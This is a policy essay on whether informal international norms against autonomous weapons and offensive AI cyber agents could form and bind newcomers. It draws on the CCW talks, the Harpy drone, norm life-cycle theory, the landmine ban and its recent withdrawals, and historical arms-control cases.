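# Can an Informal Norm Against Autonomous or Offensive AI Form and Bind New Entrants?

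## What would the norm forbid, and what would it mean to be bound by it?

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have for decades used air defence systems and guided missiles that automate part of the targeting (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 the members gave themselves two more years to work out an "instrument", but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

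Offensive AI is a wider term that covers any AI system used to attack. Here it mostly means systems that carry out cyber operations by breaking into other people's computers, stealing from them or disabling them.

Until a treaty exists, any shared restraint beyond existing law has to be an informal norm, based on practice, pledges or expectation. Whether such a norm could form, and whether it would bind a state or company that had no part in making it, depends a good deal on what it would forbid and what "bind" means.

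### How a norm differs from a habit, a taboo and a law

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition of a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" separates a norm from a habit. Most navies paint their warships grey, but a navy that switched to green would not owe anyone an explanation. A navy that shelled a hospital ship would, because other people think the act is wrong as well as unusual.

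A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable and never weigh the consequences. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that obedience to a deeply internalised norm provokes no reaction, so a government isn't praised for following one.

Whether a norm is legally binding is separate from how strong it is. A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal duties for the states that join it. A customary rule is unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. An informal norm may have the same content as a treaty or customary rule without creating a legal duty. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) describes social norms as flexible counterparts to codified law that are useful where regulation does not yet exist.

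A norm can exist while people break it. In the 1990s, while a norm against landmines was emerging, the United States kept mines in South Korea and explained at length why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that without the norm, there would have been nothing to explain. They therefore treat the justification and disapproval around a breach as evidence of a norm, and deliberately keep this separate from the number of breaches. This is sound method, because anyone who defines a norm by obedience cannot then ask whether norms cause obedience. The definition already assumes the answer.

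An excuse is decent evidence that a norm exists but weak evidence that it restrains anybody, because excuses are easy to make. Sweijs and Romansky list several ways to have a norm's benefits without its burdens: a state can perform adherence for the sake of its reputation, stretch the wording until its own conduct fits, or violate the norm outright and describe the violation as compliance. The kind of excuse matters too. A state that says "We need mines on this one border" concedes that mines elsewhere would be harder to defend. A state that flatly denies the need for any rule makes no such concession, and Russia's position on autonomous weapons is closer to this. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions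 or prohibitions.

Bode and colleagues argue that the way armies design and use weapons can settle what counts as appropriate, quietly and outside any conference. On their account, decades of air defence practice have already produced an emerging norm of diminished human control, which is a danger for anyone hoping to build the opposite norm. But they also say that nobody has publicly expressed the emerging norm, and by the test of justification and disapproval it looks more like a habit that could become a norm.

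### From approving each strike to setting an area and a target type

Autonomy in weapons comes in degrees. With a human "in the loop", the weapon may find and track a target, but it fires only when a person approves the strike. With a human "on the loop", the weapon proceeds unless a supervisor stops it, and the supervisor may have only a short time to do so. At the far end, a person sets the area, the period and the type of target, then leaves the weapon to operate. *Target profiles* (Moyes 2020) breaks this last arrangement into steps. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, the system checks the data against set conditions, and it applies force if the conditions are met, all within an "envelope" of time and space in which no human takes part.

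The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that circles while it searches for a target to crash into), is at this far end. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, describes how it works. An operator can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air defence signatures, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it aborts.

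Human control is the degree of human judgement that a rule requires over the use of force. A system's position on the scale is not enough to show how much control a person has. Bode and colleagues argue that for control to mean much, an operator needs to understand how the system reaches its outputs, know enough about the situation, and be able to question its recommendations. They report that operators of air defence systems often lack these conditions. An operator who approves a list they cannot check is in the loop but controls very little, while a commander who sends a Harpy over a stretch of desert that holds only military radars may have exercised a fair amount of judgement before launch.

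The main dispute is whether judgement before launch is enough. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which prepares texts for the members, faced this question in drafting sessions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* quotes it as whether control can be exercised indirectly, before the system selects a target. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

Changing one word in a definition can change which weapons a norm covers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, while US policy defines them by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the technology is. The GGE on LAWS's provisional draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. A bill in the U.S. Congress uses "or" instead of "and", so on its face it would also cover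 a weapon that only identifies targets and leaves the firing to a person.

By September 2026 the group's chair had given a more exact reading, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Whether a system is autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It is autonomous if people name a category of target and the machine selects which objects in that category to attack. The chair distinguished this from cases where the attackers themselves pick out a particular group, such as one formation of vehicles. On this reading the Harpy is clearly an autonomous weapon, because its users specify only "hostile radars" and the weapon selects which radar to attack.

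### The same scale for offensive AI, and the gap between building and using

Cyber operations fit a similar scale. A person can ask an AI system for code that exploits a flaw in one server, inspect the code and run it. Or the person can name a network and let an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, find its own way in. At the far end of the scale, the person supplies only the goal, and the agent chooses whose computers to attack. Limits are harder to set for cyber operations than for weapons. A drone's fuel limits how far it can fly, but nothing similar confines an agent on a network, and it may reach machines its operator didn't know existed.

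All of this concerns deployment. A norm could also cover development, but states have so far been reluctant to address it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the expert group's final text of September 2026 dropped its references to design and development. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records Austria regretting the loss of a paragraph that had covered manufacturing.

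A norm on use alone is easier to monitor, because outsiders can sometimes see an attack but not the work inside a laboratory. However, it leaves every signatory free to build the weapon, train with it and stockpile it, which is a short step from using it. Sweijs and Romansky want norms along the whole chain from production through proliferation to use. That would be difficult with offensive AI, because a system that can find flaws in software is useful both to attackers and to the people who repair those flaws, and a ban on development would have to distinguish between the two purposes.

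### Four candidate prohibitions

"No autonomous weapons and no offensive AI" is too broad for anyone to follow as stated. It helps to distinguish four narrower versions.

| Prohibition on | Would rule out | Would leave alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | A drone that searches an area for human figures and attacks them | A drone that searches for radars; a drone that attacks a person only after an operator approves the strike |
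| Any weapon used without human control | Any weapon, whatever its target, whose users exercise less judgement than the norm requires | Autonomous weapons under "enough" control |
| AI authority over nuclear launch | An AI system able to order or carry out a launch without a human decision | AI in early warning, intelligence and planning |
| AI agents that attack computer systems on their own | An agent that breaks into systems without a person approving the attack | AI that writes attack code for a human operator; agents that test a network with its owner's permission |

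The ban on weapons aimed at people resembles a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war. According to Anews, the ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target humans or are unpredictable, and to restrict the rest.

The table's candidate ban on weapons without human control is similar to the UN Secretary-General's proposal. According to UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he wants to prohibit systems that function without human control or oversight "and" cannot comply with the laws of war. A state could therefore argue that an unsupervised weapon that does comply is subject only to regulation. The candidate ban is stricter because it drops the second condition.

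For nuclear weapons, the prohibition is simple to word because the question is whether a machine can launch. The hard case, just outside that wording, is an officer who has minutes to confirm an AI-generated attack warning but still formally makes the decision. The prohibition would do nothing about excessive trust in automated processes, which Bode and colleagues count as a security threat in its own right, in the nuclear sphere among others.

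The Harpy carries no nuclear weapon and attacks no computer network, so the last two prohibitions on the list do not apply to it. Neither does the ban on weapons aimed at people, because the Harpy's library holds radar signatures. A strike may kill the radar's crew, but they are not the target. The ban would apply if the library held human shapes instead. The requirement for human control would forbid the Harpy if a person must approve each strike, but would allow it if choosing the area and the target type is enough.

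Sari's Lieber Institute article shows why lawyers cannot easily settle this. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the particular object under attack is a lawful target. The Harpy's designers and operators can decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be, but they cannot check a particular radar before launch because nobody has found it yet, so the weapon does that check. The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal judgements at activation for every strike that could follow, which is why it wants tight limits on target type, area and duration. Sari replies that a rule reserving every legal judgement to humans would, if taken literally, outlaw all autonomous weapons, which the ICRC itself does not ask for. His argument is strong against the literal rule but weaker against the limits, since there may be little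 left to verify in a small enough area with only military radars.

The ban on weapons aimed at people is fairly clear, but it would allow fully autonomous weapons aimed at anything else. The ban on weapons without human control could cover nearly all autonomous weapons or nearly none, depending on what counts as control. Clarity probably matters more for an informal norm than for a treaty, because no court will rule on what the norm means and a violator can sincerely claim to have met a vague standard.

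A clearly worded prohibition does not settle whether someone has breached it. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya, and many newspapers announced the first use of a killer robot. Bode and colleagues add that the maker's chief executive denied this was possible, saying the drone cannot select a target and attack unless an operator pushes the button. Whether there was a flagrant breach of the plainest of the four prohibitions or none at all depends on whether he was right, which would be hard to tell from the wreckage because it would look much the same either way.

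### Three senses of "bound"

Saying that a norm binds someone can mean that the law obliges them to comply, that others expect them to comply and will disapprove if they don't, or that they are better off complying. The landmine case shows that these don't always go together. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so the treaty gave it no legal duty to give them up. Other governments and campaigners still expected it to do so, and it felt enough pressure to respond. But it judged itself better off keeping mines in Korea.

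Diplomats take great care over wording that could bind states legally. The chair of the expert group explained in September 2026 that he had removed a whole paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Türkiye joined the consensus only after putting on record that the text created no new obligations and that agreeing to it did not mean accepting its provisions as settled customary law. Others can still criticize Türkiye for departing from the text, but on this basis alone they could accuse it only of bad conduct, not of breaking the law.

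A state can be better off complying with a norm for reasons that have nothing to do with the norm. An army that doesn't use person-hunting drones because they might kill its own soldiers is being prudent, and would make the same choice without the norm. The norm influences a self-interested state only if it changes what the state stands to gain or lose, for example because allies would stop selling it parts or an enemy would respond in kind. Sweijs and Romansky warn that those who condemn a breach often have few tools to punish it.

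### Who counts as a newcomer

A new entrant is a state, company or armed group that took no part in forming the norm and acquires the capability afterward. Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with "a given identity", so a standard for responsible states may not apply to a start-up or a militia.

A state that acquires these weapons later is the simplest case. It has diplomats, allies and a reputation, so disapproval can influence it, and customary law may bind it too. Such newcomers may also be rarer than they sound, because many countries that do not yet have these weapons are already taking part in the talks. The expert group's chair put the number of parties at 128. A state that took part and agreed to the text has had some role, however small, in making the norm.

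Treaties place duties on states, so they affect a new company only indirectly. The company mostly answers to the law of the country where it operates, and its competitors' pledges may be the only norm that applies to it directly. Sweijs and Romansky distinguish norms that governments promote for states from the standards and protocols that non-state actors set. The latter would already be in place for a company founded next year.

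An armed group has no seat at the talks in Geneva and often doesn't want one. The laws of war do apply to organised groups that fight in civil wars, so it may have legal duties that a software firm lacks. It is less clear that social expectations would restrain it. A group that wants recognition as a government has reason to care what outsiders think, but one that relies on terror may want to horrify them.

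A new government of a founding state fits the definition badly, because the state acquired the capability long ago and helped write the rule. It belongs on the list because the people who made the promise have left office. Treaties survive a change of government, but informal pledges and national policies have no such protection. The US rules on autonomy in weapons, for example, are a Defense Department directive from 2012, which the Congressional Research Service says was most recently updated in January 2023. A later administration can revise it again without asking any other country.

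## How do norms against weapons form and spread?

A government that inherits an informal norm has little reason to keep it unless it expects others to object if it stops. Finnemore and Sikkink's "life cycle" is the usual account of how such expectations arise. In the first stage, emergence, a few people persuade some governments that a practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, the norm cascades, and others adopt it ever faster because so many already have. In the last stage, internalisation, compliance becomes routine and nobody debates it. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons, and many norms never get past the first.

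The norm against anti-personnel landmines went through most of this cycle within a few years. It is a good test because armies used and valued the weapon, and several great powers refused to take part. Five of the states that adopted the norm have since left it.

### Emergence: campaigners persuade the first governments

Finnemore and Sikkink use the term "norm entrepreneurs" for the people who start the process. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Genevan who saw the battlefield of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. At the time, commanders treated captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince commanders that sparing the wounded was both right and compatible with winning.

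It is hard to explain why people take up such causes without mentioning empathy, altruism or belief in an idea, but they can still be very calculating about methods. Private groups can rarely force a powerful state to do anything, so they have to persuade it, and their choice of words matters a lot. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress, partly because many people approve of male circumcision. They gained far more support once they called the practice "mutilation" and presented it as violence against women. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, either one they build themselves or an existing body such as the United Nations.

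Armies regarded landmines as a lawful and effective defensive weapon for guarding borders. In 1992 Human Rights Watch and several other groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which grew to more than a thousand organisations. Campaigners collected figures from field hospitals and published photographs of people who had lost limbs. They also disputed the military value of mines and documented the burden on farmers and clinics long after a war. Finnemore and Sikkink cite an argument by Sikkink and Margaret Keck that norms spread most easily across cultures when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. The norm against landmines fits both conditions, because a mine directly injures the farmer who steps on it.

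The campaign against anti-personnel mines first sought a ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but a review of the convention in 1995 and 1996 produced only tighter rules, which treated long-lasting mines differently from "smart" mines that switch themselves off. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the United Nations. Only states that already supported a ban could vote, and a two-thirds majority was enough. After 14 months of talks, more than 120 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. It prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines.

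### The tipping point: a third of states, including some that matter

A norm passes from emergence to cascade at a tipping point, when a "critical mass" of states has adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that norms rarely tip before one-third of all states have adopted them, and that the adopters must include some critical states, meaning states without which "the achievement of the substantive norm goal is compromised".

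The landmine case fits the numerical condition well. By May 1997 about 60 governments, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban, and many more joined them in the following months. Women's suffrage fits too, since 20 states, again about a third, had adopted it by 1930.

However, two successful campaigns that fit the one-third figure do not show that norms tip at that point. Testing this would also require looking at campaigns that reached a third of states and stalled, and at ones that took off earlier. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way of predicting it. They also suggest that a treaty's entry into force could serve as a rough sign of critical mass. The landmine treaty needed only 40 ratifications to enter into force, which was closer to a fifth of states than a third. The one-third figure is probably best read as meaning many states,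 but well short of most.

The condition about critical states matters more for weapons. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical, even if it sincerely supported the ban. France and Britain produced mines, and their decisions in mid-1997 to back the treaty may have helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because others admire it. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela especially influenced other African governments.

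The norm against landmines cascaded even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that a norm needs some critical states but not all of them. This is true of the cascade, but it makes the condition rather easy to satisfy. By their own definition, a country with millions of mines and a willingness to lay them looks critical, because its refusal leaves part of the problem in place. A norm can therefore spread quickly without fully achieving its purpose.

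For autonomous weapons this gap could be very wide. A hundred governments with no means of building such weapons could renounce them and pass the one-third mark without removing any weapons from the battlefield. The condition also counts only states. Finnemore and Sikkink mention in passing that campaigners sometimes go straight to companies, as environmentalists did with McDonald's over its packaging, but they don't say how many companies would make a critical mass.

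### Cascade: governments join because others have

Before a norm reaches its tipping point, governments mostly adopt it because their own citizens demand it, but afterward many adopt it without that demand. Every country that gave women the vote before 1930 did so under strong pressure from a suffrage movement at home. It took more than 80 years for the first 20 states to adopt women's suffrage. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years, including countries where nobody had campaigned for it.

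Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms spread through socialisation. Governments that already accept a norm praise those that join and criticise those that don't, and sometimes add material rewards or penalties. Campaigners and international organisations monitor what states do and publicise violations. This pressure works on reluctant governments for three reasons. They want legitimacy, partly because their own citizens judge them by what foreigners think of them. They want to conform, to show that they belong among states of a certain kind. Their leaders also want esteem from others and self-esteem.

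This part of the theory is the most relevant to newcomers. Finnemore and Sikkink apply to new states the sociological idea of "socialisation", the way a society teaches its new members how to behave. The pressure to conform can work on a newcomer that didn't help write the norm, provided it wants to belong to the group. They expect governments that feel insecure about their standing to embrace new norms most eagerly, which is encouraging if the newcomer is a young state looking for recognition. But they also cite research suggesting that the same wish for status sometimes leads developing countries to buy advanced weapons, with little thought of how they would fight with them.

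Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, disputes part of this picture. She studied the early phase of the cascades against landmines and cluster munitions, which are bombs that scatter many smaller ones. She argues that these cascades began earlier than the theory predicts, and that governments joined early on because they hoped to be leaders and campaigners praised them for it, with little influence from imitation or shaming. She also argues that a norm can take off *because* great powers oppose it. If she is right, a norm against autonomous weapons could take off without support from the United States, Russia or China. But the ambition to lead is a much better explanation for the first governments to join than for the hundredth, which can no longer be a leader and would need another reason to comply.

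Finnemore and Sikkink say that a norm usually has to be built into specific rules and organisations before it can reach a tipping point, because written rules settle what counts as a violation and help states coordinate their response. They do not treat this as necessary, however, since women's suffrage spread rapidly without a treaty or any other international rules behind it. Suffrage is the best precedent in their article for an informal norm, but it applies less well to weapons. A country may be worse off if it gives up a weapon and its neighbour does not, a risk it does not run by letting women vote.

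### Internalisation: habit, training and institutions

At the end of the cycle, people follow the norm without thinking about it. Few governments now discuss whether slavery is useful or whether medics deserve protection in war. Much of this is due to professional training, which teaches values along with skills. Officials then bring those values to the agencies they run. Repetition also helps, because people who follow a procedure often enough come to see it as normal. The Red Cross became the main teacher of the rule Dunant had campaigned for. It helped armies train soldiers in the rule and collected reports of violations.

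An internalised norm would be the most useful kind for binding new entrants, because a recruit or an engineer would learn it as part of the job. It is also the hardest to observe, because people who never consider building a weapon give no speeches explaining why they refrained.

### What outsiders and deserters did about landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty changed the behaviour of states that never joined. In the years that followed, the trade in anti-personnel mines nearly ceased, and their use and production fell sharply among non-members as well as members. The United States is the clearest example of a non-member that changed its behaviour. It had already stopped exporting mines in the early 1990s, and in 2014 the Obama administration limited American use to the Korean Peninsula, accepting most of the norm with one exception.

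That policy was easy to reverse. The Trump administration dropped the limit in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines for use against Russian forces. Russia, also outside the treaty, had laid mines on a huge scale after invading in 2022. Both governments had faced the same disapproval for 25 years. It probably influenced American policy, but it did not stop either of them once the mines seemed important in a war.

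In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland soon announced that it intended to leave too. The ministers said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing weapons to defend their borders. The treaty requires six months' notice. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Because the treaty binds a member at war until the conflict ends, Ukraine could not withdraw with immediate effect and announced that it was suspending the treaty instead.

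All five states that withdrew border Russia, which never accepted the norm. About 160 parties stayed, so there was no general collapse. The governments that left gave public reasons and promised to keep following the laws of war, so by the test of justification the norm still existed for them. But they had clearly not internalised it, since their parliaments openly debated leaving and voted to do so. Finland and Poland were the last two members of the European Union to complete their adoption, in 2012, which suggests that they joined partly to conform. That motive was evidently weaker than their fear of an armed neighbour.

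Many members have faced armed conflict since 1997 without leaving, so norms don't always fail when they matter. The five that left each had a powerful neighbour outside the norm and thought mines would help against it. Autonomous weapons could put many more states in that position, because a drone that needs no radio link is useful in more situations than a buried mine.

Having a formal treaty also made some difference, because the departing states had to give notice and wait, and everyone could see they were leaving. A state leaving an informal norm could stop complying and say nothing until someone noticed.

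### Why the landmine campaign is hard to copy

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of private organisations launched in 2013, modelled itself on this success. It could also point to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before armies widely used the weapons. Critics who share the campaign's aims argue that autonomous weapons differ from those earlier weapons in ways that make the old strategy a poor fit.

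| Feature | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the ban names | A familiar object | A laser designed to blind | A function that designers can add to almost any weapon |
| Typical injury | Lost limbs | Permanent blindness | None of its own |
| Main legal complaint | Mines can't tell civilians from soldiers | Needless suffering | Disputed, since some uses appear lawful |
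| Forum | Began in the CCW, finished outside it | The CCW | Mainly the CCW |

The campaign has struggled despite being well organised. Like its predecessors, it won over Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, whose support has often decided whether a weapon gets onto the diplomatic agenda. It also recruited experts, lobbied governments and taught diplomats about a difficult technology.

The campaign's arguments are harder to transfer. It first stressed that machines cannot reliably distinguish civilians from fighters. This depends partly on the quality of sensors and software, so better engineering could weaken the argument. The name "killer robots" attracts attention but also suggests science fiction, which allowed opponents to reply that the weapons did not exist yet, a weak reply given that the Harpy already did. Photographs helped greatly in the campaign against mines, but they are not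 much help here because a picture of someone killed by an autonomous drone looks the same as a picture of someone killed by a remotely piloted one.

The point about engineering is weaker than it looks, because mine producers also had a technical remedy, mines that switch themselves off, and the governments in Ottawa banned those too. They could do this partly because the campaign had already made the whole category of weapon repugnant. That seems difficult to repeat with a function that ranges gradually from ordinary guidance to full autonomy.

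The critics recommend three changes. The campaign should rest its case on human dignity, arguing that it is wrong to leave life-and-death decisions to a machine, however accurate. It should ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category that nobody can define. And it should stay in the CCW, because a treaty made elsewhere would need more support from influential governments than the campaign had in 2020, when the critics wrote. Within the CCW, it should press the members to decide by majority vote, which the convention permits.

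An advantage of the appeal to dignity is that better software cannot answer it. But the appeal lacks the short, visible causal chain from a weapon to an injured innocent that Keck and Sikkink thought made norms spread. It also applies awkwardly to weapons that target radars rather than people.

A duty of human control doesn't require a list of every forbidden machine. But "control" is a vague word, as "autonomous" is, and Finnemore and Sikkink report a common finding that clear and specific norms are more effective than ambiguous ones. The duty is still a sensible recommendation for lawyers drafting a treaty, because they can add definitions and procedures over time. A ban on weapons that hunt people is plainer, so it remains the better candidate for an informal norm.

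Majority voting would stop a single state from blocking a text, but it would not make that state accept the result. The landmine negotiators outvoted or ignored several great powers and still got a successful treaty, but landmines' military value was already in doubt. If the states building most of the autonomous weapons lose the vote, the text would mainly bind states that build few of them.

### Norms that nobody proposes

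All of this assumes that norms come from public debate. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that norms can also come from military practice, before diplomats have finished defining their terms. They make this objection to Finnemore and Sikkink, among others. Their paper sets out the theory behind the point that Bode and colleagues later made about air defence.

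Bode and Huelss base their argument on a distinction between fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right (such as human rights), and procedural norms, which concern what works well or is proper inside an organisation (such as efficiency or obedience to orders). They think a procedural norm can gradually change people's idea of what is right, whereas scholars usually assume that procedures carry out fundamental norms.

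A norm that machines may select their own targets might form without anyone proposing it. A weapon that has to send data to a person and wait for an answer is slower than one that doesn't, and an enemy can jam the connection. Removing the person from the immediate decision solves both problems, so an air force would see it as good design. Once one country had done it, its rivals would feel they were falling behind and do the same. Officers would train on the new systems and come to see them as normal. The public would hear that machines keep soldiers out of danger, and would come to see a choice made for efficiency as a moral one.

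Bode and Huelss's main evidence is the American use of armed drones against suspected terrorists. The strikes remained legally contested but became an established way of using force. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat to the country. They argue that this routine use made it harder to object when other states did the same.

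Drone strikes support Bode and Huelss's claim that practice can make a form of killing seem ordinary. They are weaker evidence that this happens without public debate, because people argued about the strikes constantly and American officials defended them in public. The drones also had human pilots, and Bode and Huelss's 2018 claims about autonomous weapons themselves were largely a forecast.

Bode and Huelss concede that some procedural norms work against autonomy. Armed forces are built around control, and officers don't like handing it to software. The US military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending a lot of money on them, and one analyst found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". Bode and Huelss expect the pressure for speed to outweigh this reluctance eventually. They may be right, but that doesn't follow from the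 theory, which is only that practice can create standards, whether permissive or strict.

The objection does not refute the life cycle, because Finnemore and Sikkink do not quite claim that deliberate campaigning is the only source of norms. They say that a new norm has to compete with the standards already in place, and they allow that changes in procedure can lead gradually, and even inadvertently, to shared norms. In their scheme, habit mostly strengthens a norm late in the life cycle, whereas for Bode and Huelss habit can come first and people supply the justification later. This alternative route to a norm can operate at the same time as a campaign.

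A widespread design choice has become a norm, rather than just a habit, when people disapprove of departures from it. Evidence of that disapproval may be found inside the armed forces. Suppose an officer insists on approving each strike and misses targets as a result. Autonomy is still just a convenience if his colleagues think he was merely slow, but if they think he failed in his duty, the permissive norm has formed, at least in that army. This can happen without diplomats noticing.

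The two routes also reach newcomers differently. In the life cycle, someone has to teach the newcomer the norm, and the newcomer has to care about the teacher's opinion. A norm can spread through practice without either condition. A country that buys a loitering munition, as India and Azerbaijan did with Israel's Harop, also gets the maker's decisions about human control, and can adopt a permissive standard just by following the manual. In principle, a strict standard could spread the same way if the leading manufacturers built a requirement for human approval into their weapons and made it difficult to remove.

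When armies introduced landmines in the nineteenth century, critics called them barbarous and cowardly. Armies kept laying them, the objections faded, and mines became an ordinary weapon even though no treaty had declared them acceptable. A campaign in the 1990s reversed this in about five years, so acceptance of a weapon is not necessarily permanent. But the campaigners could point to decades of injuries, and many officers had come to think they could do without mines.

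## Which past restraints on new weapons held?

By the 1990s many officers were willing to give up landmines, so the campaign against them may make restraint look easier than it usually is. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examined a much longer record, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, and asked why some attempts worked and others didn't. Paul Scharre is a director at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank where Megan Lamberth used to work.

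### A list of 44 attempts

Their summary table has 44 entries. Each one gives the weapon, the date and the rule, says whether the rule was legally binding and why states wanted it, and ends with a short verdict. An attempt counts as a success if it restrained states in developing, building, deploying or using the weapon, even if a few of them cheated. The verdicts add up like this:

| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
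| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful, sometimes with exceptions | 24 | Expanding bullets (1899), blinding lasers (1995) |
| Mixed or partial | 5 | Incendiary weapons (1980) |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows (1097 and 1139), bombing undefended cities (1907) |
| Short-lived | 3 | Limits on the size of navies (1922–36) |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 | Limits on missile defences (1972) |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

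More than half the entries in Scharre and Lamberth's list are successes, although they call arms control the exception among states. The list includes only weapons that somebody tried to restrict, so it can't show how often states restrain a new weapon. Scharre and Lamberth don't explain how they picked the entries, and some weapons appear several times. Chemical weapons, for example, account for three successes and one failure.

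The verdicts also cover such different achievements that the overall success rate means very little. The ban on putting weapons on the moon, where they would have had little military value, is rated "successful" without qualification. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is rated generally successful "with some exceptions", one of which was a huge secret Soviet programme that continued into the 1990s.

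Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a rule's legal status has "little to no bearing on its success". Six of their entries rested on non-binding agreements or on no explicit agreement, and none of the six failed outright, while five legally binding rules did. This comparison is skewed in favor of informal norms, because a failed treaty leaves a signed text for historians to find, while a failed unwritten understanding may leave no trace and so would probably be missing from the list.

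The six informal successes were also fairly easy ones. Three were agreements to limit exports. Those on missiles and conventional weapons let members keep arms that they had a selfish reason to deny to others. The third, the Australia Group, restricts technology for chemical and biological weapons, which states have already agreed to give up. Two more successes, on anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, needed restraint only from the United States and the Soviet Union. The last concerned a saw-edged bayonet that Germany withdrew in the First World War after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers caught carrying it. The list supports a more modest claim, that states sometimes restrain themselves without a treaty and that a treaty doesn't guarantee restraint.

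Lamberth and Scharre attribute wartime restraint mainly to fear of retaliation. Their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, supports this with the political scientist James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that treaties often helped enemies agree on what to refrain from, but a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. His study is better evidence than the list of 44 because he started from wars rather than from famous weapons bans. It also complicates the claim about legal form. Domestic institutions made democracies somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty after their opponent had broken it, so a binding text does seem to matter for some states.

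### What made restraint more likely

Scharre and Lamberth group the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want a restriction, and it depends on the weapon's military value compared with its perceived horror. Horror includes cruel wounds, the killing of civilians, and the danger that a weapon will upset the political order or set off an arms race. Feasibility is whether states can make the restriction work. It requires a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, rules that armies can follow, a way to see whether others comply, and a manageable number of states whose cooperation is essential.

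Whether a restraint holds depends most on the weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. Clear lines also matter, and complete bans have held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon against some targets but not others. Negotiators can sometimes make a partial ban look complete. The cluster munitions treaty forbids the weapons "under any circumstances", but Australia made sure that the treaty's definition excluded an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank munitions.

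The need for many states to cooperate is the factor that matters most for newcomers, and several cases on the list show how an outsider can undermine a restraint. Japan's rulers almost ended firearm production in the early 1600s. They moved the gunsmiths to one city, paid them whether or not they worked, and ordered very few guns. This lasted about 250 years because Japan had weak neighbours and little internal rebellion. In 1853 an American naval squadron arrived with 64-pounder guns, while Japan's two-century-old coastal cannon fired shot of six to eight pounds. Japan soon rearmed. Henry VIII of England, who had a hostile France across the Channel, restricted gun ownership in 1523 and reversed the policy within twenty years.

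For two Cold War treaties, weapons in countries outside the treaty gave a founding state a reason, or at least an excuse, to leave. The United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences because it worried about missiles from North Korea and Iran, which the treaty didn't cover. Russia complained from 2007 that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles left China free to build them. Russia then broke that treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. A norm can therefore fail because of newcomers who never agreed to it.

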